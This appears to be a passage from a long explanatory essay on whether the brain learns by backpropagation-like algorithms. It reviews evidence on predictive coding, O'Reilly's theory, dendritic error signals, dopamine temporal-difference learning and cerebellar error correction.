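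Some evidence supports one part of this scheme. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* used light to study how a higher visual area in mice influences the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex. The feedback was relatively more suppressive when the sites sending and receiving it responded to the same part of the scene, and relatively more facilitating when they responded to distant parts. This fits predictive coding, in which a correct prediction should cancel the signal it predicts. But earlier work found the opposite arrangement in feedback from the frontal cortex, so the pattern may not hold across the whole cortex. Suppression also doesn't establish that the suppressed cells signal errors, or that their synapses learn from those errors.

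### Prospective configuration

Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, that settling of this kind is better than backpropagation and not just an approximation to it. Under backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result. Under what they call prospective configuration, the activity first moves towards the pattern the network should produce after learning, and then the weights change to make that pattern easier to produce again.

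They illustrate the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. The bear has injured its ear and hears nothing, but the smell is as strong as usual. Suppose the sight has strength 1 and drives a single hidden unit that predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three weights are 1.

Under backpropagation with a step of 0.1, the missing sound lowers two weights to 0.9, the one from sight to the hidden unit and the one from the hidden unit to sound. The weight from the hidden unit to smell doesn't change, because the bear predicted the smell correctly. At the next river, the bear expects a sound of 0.81 and a smell of only 0.9, so its prediction of the smell is now worse even though it was correct before.

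Under prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at 2/3, a compromise between the sight of the river, the silence and the smell. This makes the prediction of the smell too low, so the smell weight grows. With a step of about 0.26, the bear's expectation of the sound also falls to 0.81, but its expectation of the smell falls only to 0.97. The smell weight can compensate because the hidden unit settles before the weights change, so the error in the smell prediction appears in advance.

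In simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration did better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from one example at a time, from little data or in a changing environment. They also reported that it fitted data from several experiments on learning in people and animals. These comparisons with behaviour are useful because the two methods predict different things, but they don't identify the cells that do the settling. On an ordinary computer, the method is slow because settling takes many small steps for each example. A brain might avoid this delay if its cells settle by themselves.

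### Errors as changes over time

O'Reilly's theory, in which the error is the change in activity from prediction to outcome, does without error cells, because the same neurons represent both. In the chain, the output would be 1 during the prediction and 2 during the outcome. If the connections run in both directions, the rise in the output also raises $h$. Jang and colleagues write the learning rule as

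$$\Delta w \propto s^+r^+ - s^-r^-,$$

where $s$ is the activity of the sending cell, $r$ is that of the receiving cell, and the minus and plus signs mark the prediction and the outcome. For $w_1$, the sending cell is the input, which stays at 1, so the weight changes in proportion to the rise in $h$. A fall in $h$ would give a negative change, which takes care of signed errors. The formula also treats sender and receiver alike, so the connections in both directions receive the same change, as Kolen and Pollack's remedy requires.

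The cortex would then need a regular supply of predictions and outcomes. O'Reilly proposes that these alternate in the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Many ordinary connections from higher cortical areas produce the prediction there, and a few unusually strong connections from lower areas produce the outcome. The cells that form these strong connections fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent, so between bursts the pulvinar represents only the prediction. The pulvinar sends each state back to the cortex in turn, without subtracting one from the other.

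The subtraction has to happen at the synapse. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes, CaMKII and DAPK1, compete there. Both respond to the calcium that enters an active synapse, but CaMKII promotes strengthening and DAPK1 promotes weakening. If CaMKII follows the calcium quickly and DAPK1 slowly, CaMKII mostly reflects the outcome, while DAPK1 still reflects some of the prediction.

Simple arithmetic shows that this could work, but only with tuning. Suppose each enzyme keeps a running average of the firing rate, starting from zero, with a time constant of 50 milliseconds for the fast enzyme and 200 for the slow one. After 200 milliseconds of steady firing, the slow average lags behind the fast one, so the slow enzyme must be weighted about 1.55 times as heavily for the two to cancel. The fast average minus the weighted slow one is then $+6.3$ if firing rises from 25 to 50 spikes per second halfway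 through, $-6.3$ if it falls from 50 to 25, and zero if it stays steady at either rate. But with the same weighting, steady firing for 400 milliseconds would weaken the synapse. Under these assumptions, the enzymes' balance has to suit the length of the cycle, which experimenters could test by stretching the cycle. Jang and colleagues say that the molecular basis is still unknown and that the difference in speed is a prediction.

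### The experiment on synapses

Jang and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the rule in slices of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, from mice 16 to 18 days old. They stimulated incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second and injected a matching weak or strong current into one receiving cell. Each cell got ten 200-millisecond cycles with 400-millisecond pauses between them. About half an hour later, they compared the cell's response to a standard test pulse with its response before the cycles.

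| Input rate in each 100 ms half | Later response (before = 1) | Standard error | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 1.42 | 0.15 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 1.12 | 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 1.09 | 0.08 | 11 |

The contrast between rising and falling activity is the most convincing result. Both conditions involve the same total stimulation, so a rule that depends only on the total cannot explain the difference. The gap of 0.69 is nearly four times its standard error.

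The comparison between rising activity and steady high activity, which directly tests a simple Hebbian rule, is less clear. The gap is 0.33, about 1.9 standard errors on the published figures, which is suggestive but not decisive. The average for steady low activity is also uncertain, and is compatible with a fair amount of strengthening or weakening. A replication with more cells would help a lot.

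The receiving cells also often fired less than intended, so the experiment controlled the current they received better than their firing. O'Reilly's group thinks the same rule applies in this part of the hippocampus, but the theory is mainly about the neocortex, the large layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. These slices can't show whether neocortical synapses behave the same way.

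### Errors in dendrites and bursts

Other proposals keep the error separate from the neuron's main signal by putting it in a different part of the cell. A pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, receives its inputs on branches called dendrites. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* (2023) explains that signals from lower areas arrive near the cell body, while contextual signals from other areas arrive at the far end of a long branch, the apical dendrite. A unit in an artificial network lacks this division because it adds up all its inputs at one point.

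*Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (2018) uses this division to find the error without a separate backward pass. Feedback from the layer above excites the apical dendrite, and local inhibitory cells learn to cancel it completely when nothing unexpected is happening. When a teaching signal changes the activity above, the inhibition no longer matches the feedback. In the chain, the ordinary feedback is $2\times1=2$, and inhibition of 2 cancels it. If the target raises the output to 2, the feedback becomes $2\times2=4$, which leaves $+2$, the error needed to update $w_1$. This leftover voltage spreads to the cell body and alters its firing, and the synapses from below change until the network predicts the teaching signal and the cancellation is complete again. The feedback connection still needs a suitable strength, so this circuit doesn't solve the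 weight transport problem by itself.

An earlier model in the 2023 review runs the network in two phases, first without a target and then with a signal that stimulates the correct output cell. The apical dendrites respond with plateaus, which are long-lasting rises in voltage. The forward synapses change to reduce the difference between the plateaus in the two phases. This gives each synapse a local error signal, but it requires separate phases, which the inhibitory circuit avoids.

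Bursts offer another way to keep two messages separate on the same axon. A cell might produce 20 events a second, each either a single spike or a rapid burst, with bursts normally making up 20% of them. Feedback to the apical dendrite could raise that share to 30% without changing the number of events. Synapses whose response fades during rapid firing pass on the events, and synapses whose response grows pass on the bursts, so the forward signal and the error can go to different places. A burst share above 20% is a signal to strengthen synapses, and a share below 20% is a signal to weaken them.

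Plateaus may also help with stored activity. Jang and colleagues describe research on a fast form of plasticity in the hippocampus, in which a plateau changes synapses that were active up to several seconds earlier. Each synapse keeps a temporary trace of its activity, so the teaching signal can arrive late. Researchers have recently described a similar mechanism in the neocortex. Jang and colleagues regard this fast plasticity as a way to adjust a region's output quickly, alongside slower learning by their own rule.

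### Recording error signals in learning mice

In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for individual error signals in dendrites. To know how each neuron contributed to the task, they set its contribution themselves. They connected two small groups of neurons in each mouse's cortex, four or five cells per group, to a striped pattern on a screen. The average activity of the "plus" group minus that of the "minus" group rotated the pattern, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. More activity in a plus cell therefore helped the mouse get the reward, while more activity in a minus cell made it harder.

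Six mice learned the task. The researchers tracked activity near the cell body and further up the apical dendrite, using a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell. The two places usually became active together, but the dendrite's response was sometimes larger or smaller than the cell body's response would predict. The researchers used this difference to measure the dendrite's own signal. From these differences, they could tell successful from unsuccessful trials 57% of the time before the outcome, and rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time afterwards. Chance was 50%, so the signals carried only a little information.

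When the error was shrinking, the plus cells' dendrites were relatively more active and the minus cells' relatively less active. When it was growing, the pattern reversed. This held in all six mice. It is hard to explain with a single signal broadcast to every cell, such as a general burst of dopamine, because that should affect both groups in the same way. According to MIT, neuroscientists had doubted that living cells and circuits were precise enough to deliver a tailored signal to each neuron.

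The team also used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress apical dendrites. The error-related signals disappeared and the mice's learning suffered. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but the inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, so it did not remove only the error signal. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the dendritic signals guide changes in synapses or mainly help to control behaviour from moment to moment. A mouse that notices the pattern turning the wrong way may try to correct it, and the signal could be part of that correction.

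Their result supports individually tailored error signals more than it supports backpropagation. The plus and minus cells controlled the screen directly, like the last weight in the chain, so assigning credit to them is easy. Backpropagation is needed for cells whose effects pass through other cells. Neurons outside the two groups showed the same opposite pattern if their activity was correlated with one group or the other. This hints at something more general, but nobody knows what effect those neurons had on the task.

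The dendritic signals also followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, not its size, whereas the signal in standard backpropagation depends on the size. This finding does not confirm O'Reilly's theory, despite a superficial resemblance, because the Francioni team measured changes in the animal's performance over two-second windows, while O'Reilly's rule concerns changes in a neuron's activity within a fifth of a second.

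### Looking for the backward pass in people

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of a backward pass in the human brain. The researchers fed photographs to DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels, and recorded its forward activity and the gradients that backpropagation sends through its layers. They then tested how well a linear formula could use each to predict people's brain responses to the same photographs.

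The responses came from two existing datasets. Eight people had each looked at 10,000 scenes in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen and shows where activity occurs. Four others had looked at 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons and shows when activity occurs. If the visual system ran backpropagation with a separate backward stream, the gradients should predict brain activity, do so later than the forward activity does, and match the brain's areas from the top of the hierarchy down.

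The gradients predicted brain activity. They also improved on predictions from the forward activity alone, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after an image appeared.

The gradients were in the wrong order, though. In the forward direction, the model's early layers best matched the early visual areas and its later layers matched areas further along, with a correlation of 0.35 between an area's distance from the primary visual cortex and its best-matching layer. For the gradients, the correlation was $-0.27$, so early visual areas tended to match the gradients of late layers. The timing didn't fit either, because the gradients of every layer matched the MEG signal best at the same moment as the model's last forward layer did. A backward sweep should have come later and moved down layer by layer. The researchers found the same general pattern when they combined eight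 vision models.

This is evidence against the cortex using backpropagation as machine learning textbooks diagram it, but weaker evidence against the other proposals. In O'Reilly's theory, the error exists only as a change in the cells that also carry the forward signal, so there is no separate backward stream to find. Other theories locate the error in particular layers of the cortex or in the apical dendrites, which neither kind of scan can isolate. The MEG data had one sample every 33 milliseconds, which was enough to show the forward order but could have blurred a faster backward sweep.

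The choice of loss also matters, because a brain that ran backpropagation on a different loss would have different gradients. The gradients here came from the loss of an image model that learns by matching one network's output to that of a slowly changing copy, and nobody thinks the people in the scanner were learning that task. Raugel and colleagues conclude that any gradient-based learning in the brain lacks the expected signature in space and time, and they suggest invasive recordings or animal experiments as a next step.

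### O'Reilly's claim to the only theory

In June 2026, O'Reilly claimed that only his group's theory sufficiently explains how the neocortex learns, a conclusion he calls deliberately provocative. He uses Marr's three levels as tests, requiring a theory to have a learning method powerful enough for human-level intelligence, known circuits that can carry it out, and a detailed account of the chemistry. He thinks that only backpropagation is powerful enough, that cortical circuits can best approximate it through changes over time, and that competing enzymes supply the chemistry.

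O'Reilly's argument that only backpropagation is powerful enough relies on its success in engineering. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed many kinds of neural network and found that the largest-scale successes still use backpropagation or methods closely derived from gradients. But they also point out that mainstream chips suit the large, synchronised calculations of backpropagation and handle scattered local updates poorly. Engineers' experience therefore partly reflects their hardware, which is very different from a brain. The success of exact backpropagation in large language models also doesn't guarantee that O'Reilly's approximation would work as well. His group's simulations with spiking neurons have learned a range of cognitive tasks, which is useful evidence, but those tasks are much less demanding than what large language models do.

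Deep networks can learn without computing or approximating gradients, at least on a small scale. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, a master's thesis at Bocconi University, Scardecchia (2025) let a network settle under the influence of an input and its correct answer, then used a local rule to make the settled state more stable. The network learned a harder version of a standard task of recognising handwritten digits. This is far from training a language model, and Scardecchia leaves larger tasks to future work. But the result weakens the argument that methods without gradients can't work because none has yet worked at scale.

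O'Reilly's main objection to the circuits predictive coding requires is that they need different cells for predictions, outcomes and errors, with separate pathways between them. He finds no significant evidence of such segregation. He also objects that the standard version sends only errors up to higher areas, although cells there clearly represent what an animal is seeing. Supporters of predictive coding often cite neurons' weaker response to expected events. He replies that neurons also respond less as they adapt to a stimulus, which can explain the effect within his own theory.

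These objections to the standard version of predictive coding are fair, but other theories besides his remain viable. The suppressive feedback in the mouse visual cortex fits predictive coding better than it fits a scheme built on mutual excitation, although his theory could also allow for inhibition. The dendritic signals that the Francioni team recorded fit theories that keep errors in a separate part of the cell and don't need separate populations of error cells. Song and colleagues dispute the underlying assumption that a good theory of the cortex should approximate backpropagation.

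The chemistry is the least certain part of his theory, because it depends on a difference in speed between two enzymes that his group predicts but has not measured. On the present evidence, the theory is a serious candidate with an unusually clear experimental test behind it, but the claim that it is the only one is too strong.

### What each outcome would settle

If experimenters found a cortical circuit that computes each cell's share of the error through several layers and changes that cell's synapses accordingly, the narrow claim would be largely right about that circuit, and Fodor's premise that the brain cannot implement backpropagation would be false. The finding would leave open what loss the circuit reduces and whether the rest of the brain learns the same way.

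If synapses learn from changes over time or from signals in dendrites, the narrow claim depends on how closely their weight changes match backpropagation's. Requiring only that the changes help would be too weak a test, because the rewriting theorem would then count almost any successful rule as gradient descent. The chain provides a stricter one. Backpropagation changes its two weights in the ratio 4 to 1, and predictive coding, at full strength, changes them in the ratio 2.2 to 1. An experimenter who could measure the equivalent changes at two successive synapses could tell the methods apart, and a ratio close to 4 to 1 would justify saying that the circuit approximates backpropagation. At a coarser level of description, both methods pass an error back through $w_2$, so someone could reasonably call them related whatever the result.

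Evidence for prospective configuration would count against the narrow claim, because it would suggest that the brain learns by a method most engineers don't use. But it wouldn't support the view that machines cannot learn as brains do, because Song and colleagues ran their method on computers. If the method does learn better from little data, engineers have a reason to adopt it.

Experiments could also show that cortical cells receive no individual error signals, only a broadcast reward and some random variation. The narrow claim would then be false of the cortex. Because random changes alone are too slow, neuroscientists would need to find something else that makes human learning fast, such as useful structure present from birth.

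All of these results are consistent with the broad claim, because each describes a way that experience changes a brain so that it performs better.

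## Reward learning in dopamine neurons and error correction in the cerebellum

Some learning algorithms don't need backpropagation, and neuroscientists have matched two of them to particular parts of the brain. One is temporal-difference learning, matched to midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical that influences other neurons. The other is single-layer supervised learning, matched to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. These are probably the best cases for saying that part of the brain runs a specific machine learning algorithm.

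### From blocking to temporal differences

The first of these algorithms came from research on animals. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and a sound then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns little about the sound, even though food always follows it. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in the late 1960s. It suggests that animals learn from a reward only if they did not fully predict it.

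Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in 1972, which is the line-fitter's rule with cues as the inputs. Each cue has a weight, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the weights of the cues present. Each of those weights changes in proportion to the error in that prediction. If the light already predicts all the food, the error is zero and the sound's weight stays at zero.

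The formula treats a whole trial as a single event, so it can't explain how an animal knows when to expect its food. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to learning from moment to moment. In their method, each moment has a value $V$, which estimates all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The learner doesn't have to wait for those rewards to correct its estimate, because it can compare successive predictions:

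$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next moment, minus the value of the current moment, $V_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The learner then changes $V_t$ by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and then juice arrives as a reward of 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let each value start at 0 and change by half its error. The light comes without warning, so we can keep the value of the moment before it at 0.

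| Trial | Error when light comes on | Error when pause begins | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| Third | +0.20 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| After many trials | +0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | +0.81 | 0 | −1 |

The first trial raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the light gains value because it leads to the pause, which now has value. Credit thus moves back from the juice to its earliest sign, the light. The pause ends up with a value of 1 and the light with 0.9.

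Temporal-difference learning is not plain gradient descent on any loss. It fails the same test as the pair of brain regions with conflicting aims, because the value of the pause affects how the value of the light changes, but not vice versa.

### The recordings in monkeys

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. These neurons send fibres to the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed that the recordings closely matched the temporal-difference error.

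In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light, although no cue in between signalled that time. These three patterns match the first and last two rows of the table. Each response occurred in 55 to 80% of the neurons.

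The neurons were also sensitive to timing. When experimenters delivered a fully predicted drop of juice half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again.

Sutton and Barto had designed their method partly to explain how animals behave, so its success in predicting behaviour is not surprising. But they did not design it to fit dopamine neurons, so its match with the recordings is independent evidence about the mechanism.

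To make the model reproduce the dip at the right moment, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the brain has a separate signal, with its own weight, for each delay after the light. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over time. The model also predicts that during training, errors occur at times between the light and the juice, as in the table's middle column. For years most researchers saw no such intermediate stage, but in 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual backward shift of this kind in mice.

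Individual neurons can respond much less consistently than the average suggests. In the rat recordings reported in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, 13 of 44 neurons changed their firing significantly when a reward was unexpected, and 7 did when an expected reward failed to arrive.

### Stimulating and silencing dopamine neurons

A neuron could signal an error without causing the animal to learn. To test whether dopamine neurons cause learning, researchers use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. Dopamine neurons naturally respond to an unexpectedly good event with a burst that lasts only about 200 milliseconds. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, found that imitating this burst was enough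 to make mice repeat an action.

That result could also arise if the burst simply felt good, without working as an error. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues therefore used blocking, in which a reward arrives but teaches the animal nothing because the animal already expects it (*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, 2013). They trained rats for about two weeks to expect sugar water during a sound, then added a flashing light to the sound for four more days. One group had their dopamine neurons stimulated with a laser for a second each time the sugar water arrived. A second group got the same stimulation between trials, and a third got the laser but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to it.

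The next day, the researchers presented the flashing light alone. On the first test trial, the rats stimulated during the reward spent more time at the sugar port than either control group, so the artificial burst had apparently undone the blocking. Averaged over all three trials, however, the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p=0.055$).

The team also stimulated the neurons when an expected reward failed to arrive, which is when their firing normally drops. The rats kept going to the port much more than the controls did, even the next day, without stimulation. When Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two flavours, rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which suggests that the laser had not just made the sugar water more attractive.

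*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) cites experiments in which briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effects of a negative error. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* describes an experiment in which mice chose between two sides after seeing an image. Altering dopamine activity at the time of the reward changed what they learned, but altering it when the image appeared did not. This fits temporal-difference learning, in which an error at the image should train predictions about whatever came before the image, not the choice that follows it.

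These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine bursts cause learning, but they leave it less clear what an animal learns. In temporal-difference learning, an error only makes a cue more or less valuable. A rat in the Steinberg experiment might have gone to the port because the flashing light had become valuable in this way, or because it had learned that sugar water in particular follows the light. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three further stimulation experiments in rats, designed to distinguish these possibilities. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, even if that was another cue with no value of its own, and the cues did not gain value.

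### Many predictions at once

The standard theory implies that all dopamine neurons broadcast the same error. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested an alternative from AI research called distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system has many predictors. Some respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and others do the reverse. Together they learn the whole range of possible rewards, not just the average.

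Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 units of juice, with equal chances. A predictor that weighs good and bad surprises equally settles at 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles where $3(10-V) = V$, which is 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. If 6 units now arrive, the optimistic predictor has an error of $-1.5$, while the others have errors of $+1$ and $+3.5$. So the same reward should make some dopamine neurons fire less than usual and others fire more.

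The researchers, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, looked for this in existing recordings from a Harvard laboratory. In one task, six mice received drops of water of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. When a 5-microlitre drop arrived, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. For each neuron, the researchers estimated the drop size at which its response switched from negative to positive. Estimates from one half of the trials correlated with those from the other half at 0.58, so the differences between neurons were not just noise. The neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises also tended to switch at larger drops, as the theory predicts.

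In another task, with five other mice, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% smell and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones. About 3 would be expected by chance. Dabney and colleagues also reconstructed the approximate distribution of drop sizes from the neurons' responses.

The sample is small and combines cells from several mice. But the same diversity appeared within the mouse with the most recorded cells, so differences between mice can't fully explain it. The most persuasive result is the link between a neuron's bias and its switching point, because variety alone would not produce it.

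Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine neurons in mice also discount future rewards at different rates. An animal could use these differences to work out both how large a reward is and when it will come. For a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 in three seconds is worth about 0.73 now, and for a neuron with a factor of 0.5 it is worth 0.125. A smaller reward that came sooner could also be worth 0.73 for the first neuron, but it would be worth more than 0.125 for the second.

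### Challenges to the standard theory

Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine signals mostly fit simple temporal-difference models in tasks those models can solve. The mismatches appear when animals do something more complicated. For example, researchers reported in 2013 that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. In the table, a fully learned trial has no errors between the light and the juice, so dopamine should not rise during that time.

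Defenders replied that the rise could still be a prediction error if value increases steeply enough near the goal. With $\gamma=0.9$, values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 at successive moments give errors of 0.14 and then 0.21. That reply is weak on its own, because one can choose the values to fit the signal. HyungGoo Kim and colleagues tested it better in 2020 by suddenly moving mice forward along a virtual track. Dopamine jumped only briefly, as an error signal should, whereas a value signal should have jumped and stayed high.

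A more radical challenge came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that animals learn backwards, by asking after a reward what came before it. Suppose juice follows half of all tones and never comes without a tone. Looking forward, a tone leads to juice 50% of the time. Looking back, a tone preceded every drop. An animal can convert the backward figure into the forward one with Bayes' rule,

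$$P(\text{juice}\mid\text{tone}) = P(\text{tone}\mid\text{juice})\times\frac{P(\text{juice})}{P(\text{tone})} = 1\times\tfrac12.$$

Learning this way could save effort, because rewards are much rarer than the sights and sounds that might predict them. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. Nothing had made the drops more surprising, so an ordinary prediction error should not have grown. Jeong and colleagues reported that the results of all eight of their tests counted against the temporal-difference account and fitted their own.

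Lechen Qian and colleagues defended temporal-difference learning in 2025 with an experiment for which the theories predicted different results. They gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of a smell and a reward. The dopamine response to the smell shrank if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another smell preceded them. The backward-looking model could not explain this, but a temporal-difference model could if it represented the time between trials suitably. In such a model, unexpected rewards raise the value of the waiting period, so the smell signals a smaller improvement. Defenders have a lot of freedom in choosing how to represent that period. But artificial networks that Qian's team trained by temporal differences developed a similar representation on their own, so the team did not simply tailor it to the result.

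Others dispute that dopamine trains values. Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman argued in 2023 that mice in a simple conditioning task learned actions directly, and that dopamine set how fast they learned rather than signaling the error. The two roles are easy to confuse because a weight changes by the learning rate times the error, so doubling either one doubles the change. But the error is negative when an outcome is worse than expected, and a learning rate can't be negative. The experiments in which silencing dopamine neurons acted like a negative error are therefore hard to explain if dopamine is only a learning rate, though it might play both roles.

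In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found another kind of teaching signal. In the tail of the mouse striatum, dopamine signalled an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse did and what it usually does in that situation. This signal strengthens repeated actions whether or not they are rewarded. It could not by itself teach a mouse which action brings a reward, so Greenstreet's team concluded that it works alongside the reward prediction error to turn successful choices into habits.

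Temporal-difference learning also has trouble explaining the effect of spacing rewards apart. In the simplest model, each trial reduces the prediction error by a fixed fraction, however long the gap between trials. But Dennis Burke and colleagues reported in 2026 that the amount mice learned from each reward increased in proportion to the gap between rewards, so with ten times the gap, they needed about a tenth as many trials to learn the same thing. The model can accommodate this if its learning rate increases with the gap, but temporal-difference learning gives no reason why it should.

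### A teacher for each cell

David Marr proposed a theory of the cerebellum in 1969, and James Albus, an engineer, published a similar one in 1971. Both men started from the cerebellum's unusual wiring. Vast numbers of tiny granule cells receive signals about the body and its surroundings, and each cell combines about four of these signals. Their fibres, called parallel fibres, run to large Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. A Purkinje cell receives more than 100,000 parallel fibres but normally only one climbing fibre, which comes from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. Climbing fibres fire only about once a second, but the Purkinje cell responds strongly each time.

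Marr and Albus suggested that the parallel fibres carry the input and the climbing fibre acts as a teacher. In Albus's version, which became the standard one, the climbing fibre signals an error and weakens the synapses of parallel fibres that were recently active. We can write this as

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,x_i\,(c-c_0),$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of a parallel fibre, $w_i$ is the strength of its synapse, $c$ is the climbing fibre's firing rate and $c_0$ is its usual rate. Apart from the minus sign, this is again the line-fitter's rule of error times input. The sign makes sense because Purkinje cells inhibit their targets, so weakening their input releases a movement.

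Blinking is the best-studied example. An experimenter plays a tone and, a fraction of a second later, puffs air at an animal's eye. The puff makes climbing fibres fire, which weakens the synapses of parallel fibres that were active just before the puff. After many trials, the Purkinje cells fall quiet shortly before the puff is due, and the eye closes in time.

### Evidence from synapses and blinking

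Masao Ito and colleagues reported in 1982 that activating climbing fibres together with parallel fibres weakened the parallel-fibre synapses, as Albus had predicted more than ten years earlier.

Blocking has also been tested in the cerebellum. As an animal learns to blink, the cerebellum increasingly inhibits the inferior olive, so an expected puff produces a smaller error signal. In 1998, Jeansok Kim, David Krupa and Richard Thompson used a drug to remove this inhibition in rabbits. Blocking disappeared, and the rabbits learned about a second cue they would otherwise have ignored. The drug restored a natural error signal that the brain would have cancelled, whereas the dopamine experiment on blocking added an artificial one.

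In a 2024 study led by Megan Carey, mice still learned when stimulation of their climbing fibres replaced the air puff, and even a small reduction in the fibres' signals prevented learning. Few other proposed teaching signals in the brain are supported by such direct evidence that learning depends on them.

It is less certain that this learning depends on the weakening of parallel-fibre synapses. In 2011, Martijn Schonewille and colleagues studied mutant mice in which these synapses could not weaken in the usual way, and found that the mice still learned normally in several tests, including a blinking test. Either other changes made up for the defect or the usual weakening is only part of the mechanism. Climbing fibres can also respond to rewards and to cues that predict rewards, not only to mistakes in movement.

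### Why one trainable layer is enough

In the standard account, learning changes only the synapses onto the Purkinje cell, and the earlier wiring stays fixed. Each of these synapses therefore acts directly on the output cell, as the line-fitter's parameters act on its prediction. It can be adjusted using only its own input and the error signal from the climbing fibre.

But a single trainable layer can't learn everything from raw inputs. Suppose an animal should blink after a tone or a light but not after both together. If the tone and the light each have a weight of 1, the two together give 2, when the answer should be 0. A granule cell that fires only when both are present can have a weight of $-2$, which brings the sum to 0. (Parallel fibres can have the effect of a negative weight by exciting cells that inhibit the Purkinje cell.) The fixed layer of granule cells supplies such combinations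 in advance, so the trainable layer only has to learn their weights.

This approach requires many cells. Twenty signals can form 4,845 groups of four, and larger combinations would need many more. This may be one reason why the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons. The approach works well if a few simple combinations of signals are enough to decide what to do. It is much less suitable for recognising a face, because the useful combinations are hard to specify in advance. A multilayered network that learns its own features has a large advantage in that task.

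### How strong the two cases are

Marr and Albus identified the cerebellum's input, weights and teacher before the decisive experiments, so this case meets the requirement to specify the match between brain and algorithm before testing it very well. There is a strong case that the cerebellum carries out supervised error correction for simple learned reflexes such as blinking. However, the results from the mutant mice weaken the claim that the parallel-fibre synapses store everything the animal learns.

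The error is the best-identified part of dopamine-based learning. The weights probably include synapses in the striatum. Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that tiny structures on the receiving side of these synapses grew if dopamine arrived within about two seconds after the synapse was active, but not if it arrived before. This would let an error that occurs when the juice arrives change a synapse that was active when the light came on. Nobody has tracked such changes from the start of learning to the end and shown that they match the values in a table like the one above.

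It is reasonable to say that many dopamine neurons signal something close to a temporal-difference error and that this signal drives learning. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the brain runs the 1980s algorithm, with one value for each moment, one discount factor and one error sent everywhere. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal relying on a single broadcast error might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, considers such global signals unlikely to be the main means of credit assignment, though they could work with more local signals to control when and in which direction synapses change.

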